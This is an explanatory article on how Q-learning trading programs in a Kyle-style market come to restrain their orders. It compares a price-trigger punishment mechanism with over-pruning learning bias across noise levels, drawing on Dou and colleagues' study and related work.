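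The punishment is also weaker in Kyle's market. Because the market maker adjusts the price impact, a return to competition costs each trader only 3.6 per period instead of 6.9. With σu = 250 and ρ = 0.95, a trader who buys 187.5 gains 7.8, while the expected loss from punishment is at most 1.2.

In the March 2025 version of their study, Dou and colleagues explain that price triggers require prices informative enough for traders to monitor one another and price impact low enough for them to profit from what they know. In Kyle's market, price impact is low only when there is a lot of noise, which makes monitoring harder.

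When ξ is 500, information-insensitive investors hold the price impact at about 1/500 whatever the noise level. The speculators can therefore keep trading in large amounts when noise is low, and a deviation is then easy to detect from the price.

The following table compares the markets in the simulations with Kyle's. In each market, the asset is worth one unit more than average, and two traders place cartel orders until one switches to its most profitable order. The last column assumes a trigger that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

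| Market | σu | Extra units ordered | Size in standard deviations of noise | Share of deviations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 500 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 625 | nearly 100% |
| ξ = 500 | 100 | 62.5 | 0.625 | 15% |
| ξ = 5 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 6.25 | nearly 100% |
| ξ = 5 | 100 | 0.625 | 0.006 | 5% |
| Kyle's | any | a quarter of σu | 0.25 | 8% |

The third row conflicts with Dou and colleagues' interpretation of ξ = 5 as a market in which price triggers are impossible at any noise level. The investors still fix the price impact at ξ = 5, so orders don't shrink with the noise as they do in Kyle's market. With σu = 0.1, noise moves the price no more than it would with ξ = 500 and σu = 10. By the calculation above, rational traders could sustain full restraint in such a market. The impossibility result applies to values of ξ much closer to zero.

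### Faster trading and more patient traders

Sannikov and Skrzypacz reached a stronger impossibility result for product markets. They studied two firms that sell the same product and found that collusion is impossible if three conditions hold together:

- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can react to it quickly.
- The price depends only on their total output.

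A firm that reconsiders its output more often can punish a rival sooner, which reduces what the rival gains by deviating, but it must judge each price on less information. When the time between decisions becomes very short, the gain from a single deviation falls in proportion to that time, while the necessary probability of a false alarm at each decision falls only roughly with its square root. If decisions come 100 times as often, a false alarm is about 10 times less likely at each decision, so there are about 10 times as many per hour. In the limit, the losses from price wars cancel out everything the firms gain from collusion.

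Waiting to judge several prices together doesn't solve the firms' problem, because a firm that saw a favourable first price could safely produce more for the rest of the interval, and its rival would expect this. Paying compensation instead of starting price wars doesn't help either, because the price doesn't show which firm should pay.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate how surprising the result is with two simulated price paths, one for competing firms and one for a cartel. The paths are easy to tell apart by eye, yet the firms can't sustain the cartel. To deter a deviation, they need to detect a brief change in output as it happens, which is much harder than recognizing high prices over a long period.

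Both impossibility results depend on false alarms. Sannikov and Skrzypacz take market noise as given and shorten the time between decisions, while Dou and colleagues keep one decision per period and vary the noise and the pricing rule. Their result for small ξ has no counterpart in the product market, because no market maker there adjusts the price impact to the firms' behavior.

The noise level at which price triggers fail depends on how patient traders are. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that when the time between decisions is fixed, firms can earn close to full cartel profits if they are patient enough. Patient firms have more to lose from a price war, so they can set a threshold that noise rarely crosses and still deter deviations. Patience also helps in the trading market with ξ = 500. In the example above, raising ρ from 0.95 to 0.999 raises the highest σu at which any restraint survives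 from about 64 to about 135.

In Kyle's market, patience does not make the threat of punishment effective in practice. The same calculation requires a threshold more than eight standard deviations above the expected price, which noise alone would cross less than once in 10¹⁵ periods. The threat would matter only to traders who gave real weight to profits that far in the future.

Dou and colleagues choose a high discount factor ρ to represent high-frequency trading, in which the next period is only moments away. They set the noise separately, so in their model faster trading makes traders more patient without making each price less informative about what the others did. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that when faster trading also makes each price less informative, it can destroy restraint instead of supporting it.

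## How learning traders come to punish aggressive trading when noise is low

Unlike the rational speculators in the theory, Q-learning programs can't work out how others will respond to a price. Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute, who discussed the main study at a 2025 workshop, points out that they have no model of their opponents and act only on the state they observe. Yet Dou and colleagues found that in the market with ξ = 500 and σu = 0.1, where noise barely moves the price, the programs trade much as a price-trigger strategy prescribes.

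They attribute the punishment to pattern recognition. An order's Q-value includes the estimated value of the state that follows, and the price is part of that state. So over millions of periods, the estimates come to reflect what usually follows a given price, including the rival's response, even though nothing in the program represents a rival.

### From random orders to restraint

The programs take last period's price and value as inputs, so they can respond differently to strong price moves from competitive orders than to moderate ones from cartel orders.

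A simplified market shows how this difference develops. Suppose the asset is always worth one unit more than average, and each of two programs can order only 125 or 167 units. Their profits are then:

| Own order | Rival's order | Own profit | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 62.5 | 0.50 (moderate) |
| 167 | 125 | 69.4 | 0.58 (strong) |
| 125 | 167 | 52.1 | 0.58 (strong) |
| 167 | 167 | 55.6 | 0.67 (strong) |

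Early in training, both programs choose mostly at random. Against a random rival, the large order earns 62.5 on average and the small one 57.3, so both programs estimate a higher value for the large order in every state. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimates settle at about 1,250 for the large order and 1,245 for the small one.

As exploration fades, both programs choose the large order almost every time. Each now earns 55.6 instead of 62.5, and the estimate for the large order starts falling towards 1,111, the value of earning 55.6 in every period. According to Dou and colleagues, this decline occurs in all states. When exploration produces a moderate price, both programs still follow it with large orders, and the next price is strong again.

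Eventually the estimate for the large order falls below the one for the small order, which has changed less because the programs have rarely used it. The programs then begin to try the small order. A program that does so alone earns only 52.1, and its estimate for the small order falls too. But if both place the small order after a moderate price, each earns 62.5 and the next price is also moderate. This returns them to a state in which both place the small order, so the estimate for it climbs towards 1,250 and they become more likely to choose it again.

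After a strong price, the large order remains the better choice. As long as its rival orders 167, a program that orders 125 earns 3.5 less, and the price is strong again anyway. Restraint therefore returns only if both programs hold back, although either one can end it alone.

Heavy trading after strong prices also keeps the small order the best choice after moderate prices. A program that keeps ordering 125 while its rival does the same has expected profits worth 1,250. If it orders 167 instead, it earns 69.4 once and then faces heavy trading. Its expected profits are then worth 1,244 if the heavy trading lasts two periods, and 1,125 if it never ends. If the programs also held back after strong prices, a large order would earn an extra 6.9 without reducing later profits. The programs would come to estimate a higher value for the large order than for the small one, and they would stop holding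 back.

The following table shows how the preferred orders change in two states with the same last price, 0.60 above average.

| Last value, relative to average | Last price move | After random play | As exploration fades | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 above | Moderate | Large order | Large order, with a falling estimate | Small order |
| 0.90 above | Strong | Large order | Large order, with a falling estimate | Large order |

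In the simplified market, two large orders always produce another strong price, so heavy trading would continue until an exploratory order interrupted it. In the simulations, heavy trading fades within about two periods. The programs there have 3,100 states, the asset's value is new every period, and the programs do not necessarily prefer large orders after every strong price. A new combination of price and value can therefore lead them to place smaller orders again.

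Dou and colleagues support their explanation with heuristic arguments for a simplified model, but they do not prove that learning must take this path. Two programs could in principle settle on large orders in every state, since neither would gain by being the only one to trade less. Whether they avoid that outcome depends on the details of learning, so the evidence for price triggers comes from how the trained programs behave.

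### Responses to an unexpected price

In this market, the profit index is about 0.75 and profits are about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Random orders would produce an index almost as high, so Dou and colleagues tested the programs' strategies directly by disturbing the market after training.

The first experiment added an unexpected noise order in one period. This order went in the same direction as the speculators' own orders, so it pushed the price further from the average, as aggressive trading would. Neither program had changed its order, but the price they both observed looked as if one of them had.

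The researchers tried shocks of four sizes, which they give as percentages of a speculator's average order. At a profit index of 0.75, that order is about 113 units if the programs trade with a steady intensity. This gives the approximate sizes in the second and third columns:

| Shock, as a share of the average order | Units | Price change | Average response in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
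| 0.25% | 0.3 | 0.0006 | None |
| 2.5% | 3 | 0.006 | Heavier trading |
| 11.5% | 13 | 0.026 | Similarly heavy trading |
| 15% | 17 | 0.034 | Similarly heavy trading |

The traders responded roughly the same way to the three larger shocks, as they would under a trigger strategy, although the largest shock was six times the size of the smallest of the three. If they had simply adjusted their orders in proportion to the last price, they would have responded more strongly to the larger shocks.

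The price was further from its usual level in the period after the 2.5 per cent shock than during the shock. The shock could not have caused this directly, because each period has a new asset and new noise orders. The programs moved the price by trading more heavily.

They also traded more heavily in the second period after the shock, though the increase was much smaller than in the first. Each program's state covers only the previous period, so it no longer included the shock. But the heavy trading in the first period had produced another strong price, which could prompt more heavy trading in the second.

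The lack of response to the smallest shock is weaker evidence of a threshold, because the programs receive only a rounded price. For an asset worth one unit more than average, these rounded prices are about 0.007 apart. The smallest shock moves the price by less than a tenth of that, so in most cases it would not have changed the rounded price.

Dou and colleagues also compare these responses with those of rational speculators who use a price-trigger strategy, and the two sets of curves look very similar. However, they chose the strategy's settings to fit the simulations. Punishment lasts at most two periods, as it does among the programs. The threshold is 2.826 standard deviations of noise, which gives a profit index of about 0.75. The probability of switching to competitive orders is 0.327, which matches the average response to the largest shock. These choices explain why profits and the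 length and strength of punishment are similar, but not why the response is the same for shocks of different sizes.

The fitted probability also indicates how strong the response was. At a profit index of 0.75, competitive orders are about 14 per cent larger than restrained ones. If traders switch to competitive orders about a third of the time, their orders rise by about 5 per cent on average. This average could come from traders switching fully in some states and sessions and not at all in others, or from a mild response everywhere.

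### Forcing one trader to deviate

In the second experiment, after training, Dou and colleagues forced one program to deviate by trading more aggressively for a single period, by an amount that raised its immediate profit. The price moved further from the average and the other program's profit fell. In the next period, both programs traded more aggressively, by about the same amount on average, and both earned less than usual.

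The program that deviated joins in the punishment because both programs observe the same state and have learned to trade heavily in it. The state doesn't include a program's own last order, so it doesn't show which program deviated.

If an asset is worth one unit more than average, a profit index of 0.75 implies that each program orders 146. A program that switches to 171, the largest order on its menu, gains 1.9 and costs its rival 7.3. Averaged over all the asset values in the simulation, the gain is about 1.7. Under the fitted price-trigger strategy, the heavier trading that follows costs the deviating program about 1.9 in expected profit, slightly more than the average gain.

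Punishment this strong would only just deter the deviation on average. When the asset's value is most extreme, the immediate gain is about 5, so deviating would be profitable unless the programs traded more aggressively or punished more harshly in those states. Tran and Yu found that the rival in their low-noise market also responded to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

### Removing the last price

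The two experiments show that the programs trade more heavily after an unusually strong price, but not that this response is the reason for their restraint. The programs could have learned to hold back for some other reason.

Dou and colleagues trained programs that could not observe the last price, in a market that still had low noise and many information-insensitive investors. The programs did not learn the punishment pattern, and the profit index fell from about 0.75 to zero.

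This is the strongest causal evidence that the threat of punishment sustains the restraint, because the researchers removed the only information the threat depends on. Without the last price, a program's state consists of the last value and the current one. Both are independent random draws that no trader can influence, so a large order can't change how anyone trades in the next period. Each program then faces a series of separate one-period problems, so only competitive orders are stable. If the restraint had come from the menu of orders or from a general tendency of Q-learning to favour small orders, some of it should have survived.

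Removing the price also complicates the comparison by reducing the number of states from 3,100 to 100, so the programs gain on average 31 times as much experience of each order in each state. Their estimates should be more accurate, which could by itself remove restraint that came from poor learning. Replacing the price with a random number that also had 31 levels would keep the table the same size and separate this effect from the loss of the price's information. But poor learning alone wouldn't explain why programs that see the price respond to shocks in the way a trigger requires.

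### How close the outcome is to an equilibrium

Dou and colleagues report numerical tests suggesting that the outcome is approximately a Nash equilibrium, in that neither program would gain from a small change to the strategy it has learned. These tests don't rule out a gain from a larger change.

The theory's price-trigger strategies meet a stricter standard, subgame perfection. Each trader's strategy must be the best reply to the others' after every possible history of prices, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. This makes the threat of punishment credible, because traders must still find it worthwhile to punish once prices trigger it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the programs do not fully meet this standard.

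Once both programs hold back most of the time and exploration has ended, they rarely encounter very strong prices, so their estimates for those states may be inaccurate or out of date. A program may then punish because of an old estimate, even if another order would now earn more.

Yang asks whether programs that behave as economic theory predicts have learned its principles. A rational trader could work out how to respond to a price that had never occurred, whereas a program can only use the entry in its table for that state, however little experience went into it.

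### Patience and the number of traders

If the threat of punishment keeps the programs from trading aggressively, programs that give more weight to future profits should hold back more. Dou and colleagues varied the discount factor ρ from 0.05 to 0.95 and found that the profit index rises with ρ in the low-noise market.

The learning rule explains this because it multiplies the value of the next state, including any loss from later punishment, by ρ. In the simplified market with two possible orders, switching to the large order gains 6.9 immediately, and each period of heavy trading afterwards costs 6.9. If heavy trading lasts two periods, restraint is more profitable when ρ + ρ² is greater than 1, so ρ must be above about 0.62. If heavy trading never ends, ρ only needs to be above 0.5. Programs with a ρ of 0.05 give almost no weight to what happens after a large order.

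Dou and colleagues also increased the number of informed speculators from two to nine. The profit index fell with each added speculator from four upwards. Their theory predicts such a decline once there are enough speculators.

One possible reason is that the temptation to deviate is stronger in a larger cartel. With two traders and no limit on orders, the best deviation from the cartel order gains about 1.1 times what each trader loses per period when competition replaces cartel trading. With nine traders, the gain is about 2.8 times that loss, so a punishment of one or two periods would no longer be enough to deter it.

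But the programs can't place such large orders. With nine traders and an asset worth one unit more than average, the best deviation would be an order of 139, but the largest order on the menu is 52. Within the menu, the gain from deviating is about 1.1 times the loss per period, almost the same as with two traders. A stronger temptation to deviate therefore explains little of the decline in the simulations.

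Rounding prices may explain some of it. Dou and colleagues chose 31 price levels so that the programs can detect the price change when one of them moves one step up its menu. With more traders, each program's order is a smaller part of the total, while the levels must cover a wider range of total orders. If the number of levels stays at 31, as the baseline settings imply, one of nine programs can move about four steps up its menu before the price moves by a full level. Its rivals may not detect smaller deviations even when there is almost no noise.

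Larger groups may also find it harder to learn restraint. Two programs need to try small orders in the same state at the same time to discover that mutual restraint is profitable. With nine programs, most or all must do so before the price becomes moderate, and any that hold back too early lose profit to the rest.

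## How noisy profits teach traders to avoid large orders

In the market with ξ = 500 and σu = 100, noise trading is too heavy for the programs to use the price to keep one another from trading aggressively. Dou and colleagues explain that the last price contains so little useful information that the programs learn to trade almost as if they couldn't see it. Yet they still limit their orders and earn more than they would if they competed.

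Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning bias, a learning algorithm's tendency to abandon good but risky actions after unlucky results. They call the outcome collusion through "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from collusion through price triggers, which they label "artificial intelligence".

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Suppose the asset is worth one unit more than average and both programs buy 167, which earns each of them 55.6 on average. If the noise traders buy 200 units, they raise the price by another 0.40 and each program loses 11. If they sell 200 units, each program earns 122. The two outcomes are equally likely. With a forgetting rate α of 0.01, the first lowers each program's estimate for the order by 0.67 and the second raises it by the same amount.

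After a run of good luck, the estimate is too high, so the program keeps placing the order. New results then pull the estimate back towards the true average, and the error halves after about 70 uses. After a run of bad luck, the estimate may fall below that of another order, which the program then places instead. The learning rule updates only the estimate for the order just placed, so the estimate stays too low for as long as the program avoids that order.

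In the March 2025 version of their study, Dou and colleagues point out that an order's lucky results eventually average out, and a later unlucky run can still make the program abandon the order. Whether the program keeps an order therefore depends mainly on its worst runs.

Runs of bad luck reduce profits more on large orders than on small ones. Every unit the noise traders buy raises the price by λ, which costs a program λ on each unit of its own order. Noise therefore gives the profit from an order of x units a standard deviation of λσu × x, which is 25 for an order of 125 and 33 for an order of 167. Dou and colleagues compare the result to risk aversion. The program behaves like a trader who gives up some average profit for a steadier one, although its objective doesn't reward steadiness.

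### A worked example

A simplified example shows how a program can come to undervalue the better of two orders and keep doing so. The example has one state and ignores future payoffs, so the program estimates only the current period's profit from each order.

An estimate that gives every new result a weight of α never settles completely. If the profits vary with standard deviation s, the estimate varies around the true average with standard deviation

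s × √(α/(2 − α)).

With α = 0.01, this is about 7 per cent of s. The estimate for an order of 167 is therefore typically off by 2.4, and the estimate for 125 by 1.8. How much this matters depends on how far apart the average profits are:

| Rival's order | Average profit from 125 | Average profit from 167 | Difference | Uses of the large order before its estimate falls below the small order's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
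| 125 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 6.9 | about 9,000 |
| 167 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 3.5 | about 500 |

The last column is an average and assumes that both estimates start out correct. A state comes up once every 3,100 periods on average, so 9,000 uses take about 28 million periods and 500 uses take about 1.6 million. Training lasts between 20 million and 50 billion periods, so such runs of bad luck are to be expected.

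If the rival always orders 125, the mistake rarely lasts. The program drops the large order when that order's estimate is just below 62.5. The small order's estimate fluctuates around 62.5 and soon falls below the large order's, so the program tries the large order again and the large order's estimate recovers.

The mistake can last much longer when both programs are learning. Suppose both order 167, and a run of purchases by noise traders lowers their estimates for that order to 52, just below their estimates for 125. Both programs are affected equally because they see the same state, place the same order and pay the same price. If both switch to 125 at about the same time, each earns 62.5, and the estimate for 125 rises to that level.

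The estimate for the large order stays at 52, although an order of 167 would now earn 69.4. Without exploration, a program would return to the large order only if its estimate for the small order fell by more than 10, about six times that estimate's usual variation. Such a fall would take billions of uses of the small order. But if only one program switches to the small order, it earns 52.1 and soon goes back to the large one.

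Exploration can correct the mistake if about 90 random trials of the large order remain, which would be enough to raise its estimate above the small order's. But an average table entry receives only about 430 random trials during training. After about 32 million periods, the probability of exploring has fallen to 20 per cent and fewer than 90 of those trials remain.

With σu = 0.1, the estimate for the large order varies by only about 0.002. No plausible run of bad luck could lower it by 3.5, so the program doesn't drop the order by accident.

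In the full simulations, the programs choose among 15 orders and can reduce their orders in small steps. Against a rival who orders 167, a program that orders 150 instead of 167 earns only 0.6 less on average, and its profit varies 10 per cent less. When the averages are this close, luck can easily determine which order has the higher estimate.

Future payoffs add another kind of noise, because the value of the next asset is random and affects how much the program expects to earn next period. With ρ = 0.95, this makes the new information in each update vary by about 57, even when σu is only 0.1. But this noise is the same for every order, so it gives small orders no advantage. Programs in the low-noise market that couldn't see the last price faced it too, and their profit index was zero.

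### Evidence from a trader with no rival

Tran and Yu isolated the bias by giving a single Q-learning program a fixed price rule and no rival. The program had no memory of past periods and was set to maximise only current profit. Its orders were still smaller than the best order by a fraction of about 0.91 × √α. At α = 0.15, the value they use elsewhere, the shortfall is 35 per cent, which would cost the trader about 12 per cent of its profit.

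This restraint can't be coordination, because there is nobody to coordinate with. The range of order sizes available doesn't explain the restraint either, because it extended well above the best size. The shortfall disappeared when the program also updated its estimates for orders it hadn't placed.

The bias is probably weaker in the main study, where α = 0.01 and the same formula gives a shortfall of only 9 per cent. A typical noise order also moves the price less, by 0.2 rather than the 0.5 in the lone trader's market. Mistakes that two programs make together, as in the example above, may account for some of the remaining restraint. The narrow menu may also account for some, because less reliable estimates make the choice of order more random, and even random picks from that menu look restrained.

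Theory also supports this bias. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied the exploration rule that Dou and colleagues use. They showed that when two actions have the same average reward, the probability that the algorithm chooses the steadier action approaches 1 under a wide range of conditions. For a time, the algorithm can prefer the steadier action even if the riskier one has a higher average reward.

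Haupt and Narayanan describe two ways to remove this preference. The algorithm can reweight its results according to how likely it was to choose each action, or it can keep optimistic estimates of actions it has little data on. High starting estimates alone would probably not be enough for Dou and colleagues' programs, because their constant forgetting rate erases those estimates after a few hundred uses.

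Other learning programs show similar caution. In his discussion of the main study, Yang mentions Q-learning market makers that don't undercut one another's prices. He also mentions his own simulations of currency crises, in which Q-learning speculators attack a currency less often.

### Why a shared mistake pays

A trader that undervalues large orders hurts its own profit and raises its rival's. When both traders order 167, each earns 55.6. If one cuts its order to 125, its profit falls to 52.1 and the other's rises to 69.4. If the other makes the same mistake, both earn 62.5, because each loses 3.5 from its own mistake but gains 10.4 from the other's. The lone trader in Tran and Yu's experiment also loses from its own mistake, but has no rival whose mistake could make up for it.

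Learning errors don't always benefit the traders who make them. In *Deep Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) simulated traders that use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. When many of them traded together, their exploration made prices noisier and distorted the returns that each trader learned from. Their profits fell below the theoretical benchmark instead of rising above the competitive level. Traders gain as a group from their errors only if those errors mainly make orders moderately smaller.

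### Stable outcomes with wrong beliefs

Two traders who order 125 because they undervalue larger orders are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either could earn more by ordering 167. Dou and colleagues describe the outcome with a weaker concept from Fershtman and Pakes (2012), who introduced experience-based equilibrium in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*. It has three conditions:

- The players keep returning to the same set of states.
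- In each of these states, every player chooses the action that it values most highly.
- The players' valuations of the actions they regularly take match what those actions really earn.

Valuations of other actions need not be correct. In the worked example, both programs correctly value the small order at 62.5, but they value the large order at 52, which is off by more than 17. They never place the large order, so their experience never contradicts the error. The concept is closely related to self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs are likewise consistent with everything they observe. In a July 2024 version of the study, Dou and colleagues called the learning error "self-confirming bias".

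Under their Proposition 3.2, learning bias can sustain any trading intensity from the cartel's up to, but not including, the competitive one, whatever the level of noise or the number of information-insensitive investors. The result is this general because beliefs about unused orders are almost unrestricted, so for any restrained order, some beliefs make every larger order look worse. The proposition shows that this kind of restraint can persist, but not how much restraint programs will learn, or whether they will learn any.

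A more specific version of the theory assumes that traders overestimate the cost of noise. They value a trading intensity of χ as if it carried a penalty of

−(ς/2)χ²σu²,

where ς measures the strength of this mistaken risk aversion. The penalty grows with the square of the trading intensity, so it makes large orders look disproportionately bad.

For an asset worth one unit more than average, a competing trader with an order of x, out of a total of X, normally stops buying when 1 − λX = λx. With the penalty, it stops when

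1 − λX = (λ + ςσu²)x.

If all I traders do the same, each orders

1/[(I + 1)λ + ςσu²].

This equals the cartel order when ςσu² = (I − 1)λ. The imagined cost of noise then reduces each trader's order by as much as if the trader had counted the real cost it imposes on the others. With two traders, the condition is ςσu² = λ.

In the two-trader example, this makes an order of 167 look 12.2 worse than it is, relative to an order of 125. A trader who correctly values the order of 125 at 62.5 would value the order of 167 at 57.3 instead of 69.4, and would stay with the smaller order.

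The formula also shows why the bias restrains larger groups less. The penalty that brings two traders to the cartel order would bring nine traders only a fifth of the way there. In the simulations with σu = 100, the profit index likewise fell as the number of speculators rose from two to nine.

Dou and colleagues report that the trained programs pass formal tests for an experience-based equilibrium. The programs in the low-noise market also pass, as expected, because this type of equilibrium includes ordinary equilibria sustained by punishment. The tests therefore can't show which mechanism is at work.

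### Forcing a trader to deviate when noise is high

Dou and colleagues repeated their forced-deviation experiment with σu = 100 to find out whether the programs punish one another. As in the low-noise market, the deviating program's profit rose and the other program's profit fell.

In the low-noise market, both programs then traded more heavily. Here, the deviating program went straight back to its usual order, and the other never changed its order. The deviating program kept its whole gain. An unexpected noise order also produced no response, whereas it had set off heavy trading in the low-noise market.

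The programs don't react even when a deviation costs them money, so threats can't explain the restraint. Tran and Yu found the same in their own market, where the rival's average response was zero and the deviating trader gained about 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit.

The deviating program learns little from one success, because a single result has a weight of only 1 per cent. In the worked example, an average profit of 69.4 from the large order would raise the program's estimate for that order from 52 to about 52.2, still far below the small order's 62.5. The program would need many such results, but it no longer produces them once exploration has ended.

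The lack of a response doesn't by itself show that over-pruning caused the restraint, because programs that held back for another reason might not respond either. The effect of the forgetting rate is more direct evidence. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues report that profits rise with the forgetting rate when this bias is present, as the formula for the noise in an estimate would suggest. With α = 0.1, an estimate keeps 23 per cent of the noise in profits instead of 7 per cent, so unlucky runs mislead the program more often.

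The speed at which exploration fades had little effect on these profits, possibly because the programs have short memories. Even if a program tries a large order many times early in training, those results have almost no weight after it has used the order a few hundred more times, and a later run of bad luck can still make it stop using that order.

### Why patience matters less

In the low-noise market, more patient programs placed smaller orders, as they would under a threat of punishment. In the high-noise market (σu = 100), Dou and colleagues found that the discount factor ρ, which measures patience, had little effect. The formula for mistaken risk aversion predicts this because it doesn't include ρ.

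Tran and Yu found that more patient programs held back less, the opposite of what we would expect if a threat were keeping their orders small. Two programs that put no weight on future profit had an intensity index of 1.24, which means they traded less than a cartel would. Programs with a discount factor of 0.95 had an index of 0.86. The lone trader's shortfall also shrank as its discount factor rose.

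Noise from future payoffs may be the reason. In the example with σu = 100, a program that ignores the future gets results that vary a third more with an order of 167 than with one of 125. With ρ = 0.95, the random value of the next asset adds the same large amount of noise to both, which shrinks the difference to about 6 per cent and reduces the advantage of small orders. The same reasoning applies to the main study, so it doesn't explain why Dou and colleagues found so little effect. Their programs may have had too narrow a range of orders to choose from for the effect to show.

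### Earlier accounts of restraint through learning

Economists had noticed long before that learning programs can settle on cautious behaviour. Yang cites Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), who simulated an economy in which artificial agents learn which goods to use as money. The agents settled on goods that were cheap to store, although the economy also had an equilibrium in which agents accept goods that cost more to store because they expect to trade them later.

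Several studies of product markets found profits above the competitive level without any punishment. One of the earliest was *Q-learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model*, by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs choose how much to produce.

Later work traced high prices to what firms don't observe. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Hansen, Misra and Pai modelled firms whose sales depend on their own price, their rival's price and a random error. Each firm sees only its own price and sales. If it cuts its price and sells little, it can't tell whether demand was weak or its rival cut its price too. Speculators in a noisy market have a similar problem. Over-pruning also requires noise to affect some actions more than others.

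Dou and colleagues argue that most earlier accounts of this kind depend on restricting what the algorithms can do, while their own programs can observe past prices and consider future profits. This difference matters less in a noisy market, where, by their own explanation, the programs make almost no use of the last price and behave much like the simpler bandit algorithms.

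## Which mechanism appears in which market

Programs can punish one another only if the price shows roughly how heavily they traded, whereas over-pruning requires enough noise to make good orders look bad. The two mechanisms should therefore appear in different markets. Dou and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to the noise trading risk σu and the strength ξ of the information-insensitive investors' response to the price:

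| Market | Restraint the theory allows | Restraint the programs learned |
|---|---|---|
| High ξ, low noise | Price triggers or learning bias | Price triggers |
| High ξ, high noise | Learning bias only | Over-pruning |
| Low ξ, any noise | Learning bias only | Over-pruning |

In the first case, the theory doesn't determine which kind of restraint will appear. Dou and colleagues argue that the programs learn price triggers because a learning bias would bring less profit when noise is low. But a program doesn't choose between equilibria by comparing their profits. They also give the simpler explanation that low noise seldom causes over-pruning.

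### How restraint changes with noise

Dou and colleagues fixed ξ at 500, varied log σu from −5 to 5, and ran 1,000 sessions at each level. The logarithm must be natural, because in base 10 their example of high noise, σu = 100, would fall among the intermediate levels. The noise trading risk, σu, therefore ranges from about 0.007 to 148.

The average profit index is high when there is very little noise, falls as noise increases, and rises again once noise is heavy.

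The researchers classified each session by how its trained programs responded to an unexpected noise order. They labeled the session price-trigger if the programs traded more heavily afterwards, and over-pruning if they didn't respond. The second label is less certain, since a lack of response doesn't by itself show over-pruning.

| log σu | σu | Mechanism | Effect of more noise on the profit index |
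|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 | Up to about 3 | Mainly price triggers | Falls |
| Between 1 and 3 | 3 to 20 | A mixture of sessions | Stops falling and begins to rise |
| From about 3 | From about 20 | Mainly over-pruning | Rises |

These boundaries are approximate. In the July 2024 version of the study, Dou and colleagues put the upper limit for price triggers at a log σu of 2, or a σu of about 7.

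The limits make sense when we compare the noise with the orders. For an asset worth one unit more than average, neighbouring orders on a program's menu differ by 3.6 units. When σu is below 3, a typical noise order is smaller than this gap, so the price can reveal even small deviations. When σu is 20, a typical noise order is almost as large as the 25 units a program adds when it switches from 146 to the largest order on its menu.

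In the simplified calculation, rational traders could use punishment to sustain full cartel orders up to a σu of about 32. The programs stop using price triggers at lower noise levels. They have to learn from their own results that heavy trading leads to later losses, whereas rational traders know this from the start.

Neither mechanism works well in the middle of the range. At σu = 10, noise makes deviations hard to recognise but causes few mistakes about large orders. Noise typically throws off the estimate for an order of 167 by only 0.24, a tenth of the error at σu = 100, so bad luck will usually reverse the ranking only of orders that earn almost the same.

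Dou and colleagues also ran a very noisy market, with σu = 250, in which each program earned about 54.5 per period, a profit index of about 0.9. Programs that picked at random from the menu would reach only 0.68, so heavy noise must push them towards the smaller orders, as over-pruning would, rather than just make their choices random.

Tran and Yu's simulations partly support this pattern. A rival responded to a deviation at σu = 0.1 but not at σu = 1. However, the profit index was only 0.28 in the low-noise market, compared with 0.46 in the high-noise market, so the response brought little extra profit. Two noise levels are too few to show whether their market has a U-shaped curve.

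### Telling the mechanisms apart

Profits alone can't identify the mechanism, since the index is high at both ends of the curve. The mechanisms differ more clearly in how they respond to changes in the market:

| Change or test | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Less restraint | More restraint |
| More informed speculators | Less restraint, from four upwards | Less restraint |
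| More patience (higher ρ) | More restraint | Little effect |
| Higher forgetting rate α | Depends on how fast exploration fades | More restraint |
| Forced deviation by one program | Both trade more heavily in the next period | No reaction |

Adding speculators weakens restraint under both mechanisms, so their number doesn't help to tell the mechanisms apart. Dou and colleagues explain that in the noisy market, more speculators leave the learning bias unchanged but raise the gain from a large order. This makes the programs more likely to discover the gain while they explore.

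The evidence that larger groups restrain themselves less is weaker than it first appears. In the July 2024 version, Dou and colleagues report that profits in the low-noise market fell from 97 per cent of the cartel's with two speculators to 87 per cent with six. But competitive profits fell much further, from 89 per cent of the cartel's to 49 per cent. The profit index is about 0.73 with two speculators and 0.75 with six, so the larger group held back about as much. Six programs that picked at random from the menu would also have an index of about 0.73.

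Varying the traders' patience is a better test, although the contrast is not perfect. In the noisy market, profits stayed roughly constant as the discount factor ρ rose to 0.65, then increased slightly at higher values, whereas the theory of mistaken risk aversion predicts no increase.

### Changing how the programs learn

Dou and colleagues also varied the forgetting rate α and the speed β at which exploration fades. In the low-noise market, price triggers are harder to learn when the two settings don't match. A high α is a poor match for exploration that fades slowly, because the program forgets most of the many random trials it gathers. When exploration fades quickly, the program has few trials to learn from, and a low α keeps its estimates close to their starting values.

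In the high-noise market (σu = 100), a lower α reduced the profit index at each of four exploration speeds spanning a thousandfold range. We would expect this from over-pruning, because a lower α makes the estimates less noisy.

Next, the researchers gave the two programs different forgetting rates, chosen from 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In the low-noise market, both did best when both used 0.01, which gave each a profit index of 0.743. Neither could gain by switching to another rate.

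In the high-noise market, by contrast, the program with the lower α always earned more. It undervalued large orders less, so it traded more heavily and profited from its rival's lighter trading. But when both programs used an α of 0.001, their profit index was only 0.308 (a profit of about 50.8 per period), compared with 0.806 (about 53.8) when both used 0.1. The programs' owners would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which each would gain by using a better learner, but both would lose if both did so.

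Slow learning might explain part of this difference. The starting estimates favour large orders, and with α = 0.001 they still have about 65 per cent of their weight after the 430 random trials that an average table entry receives. However, the index also fell as α fell when exploration faded ten times as slowly. Each entry then receives about 4,300 random trials, which leave the starting estimate with only about 1 per cent of its weight.

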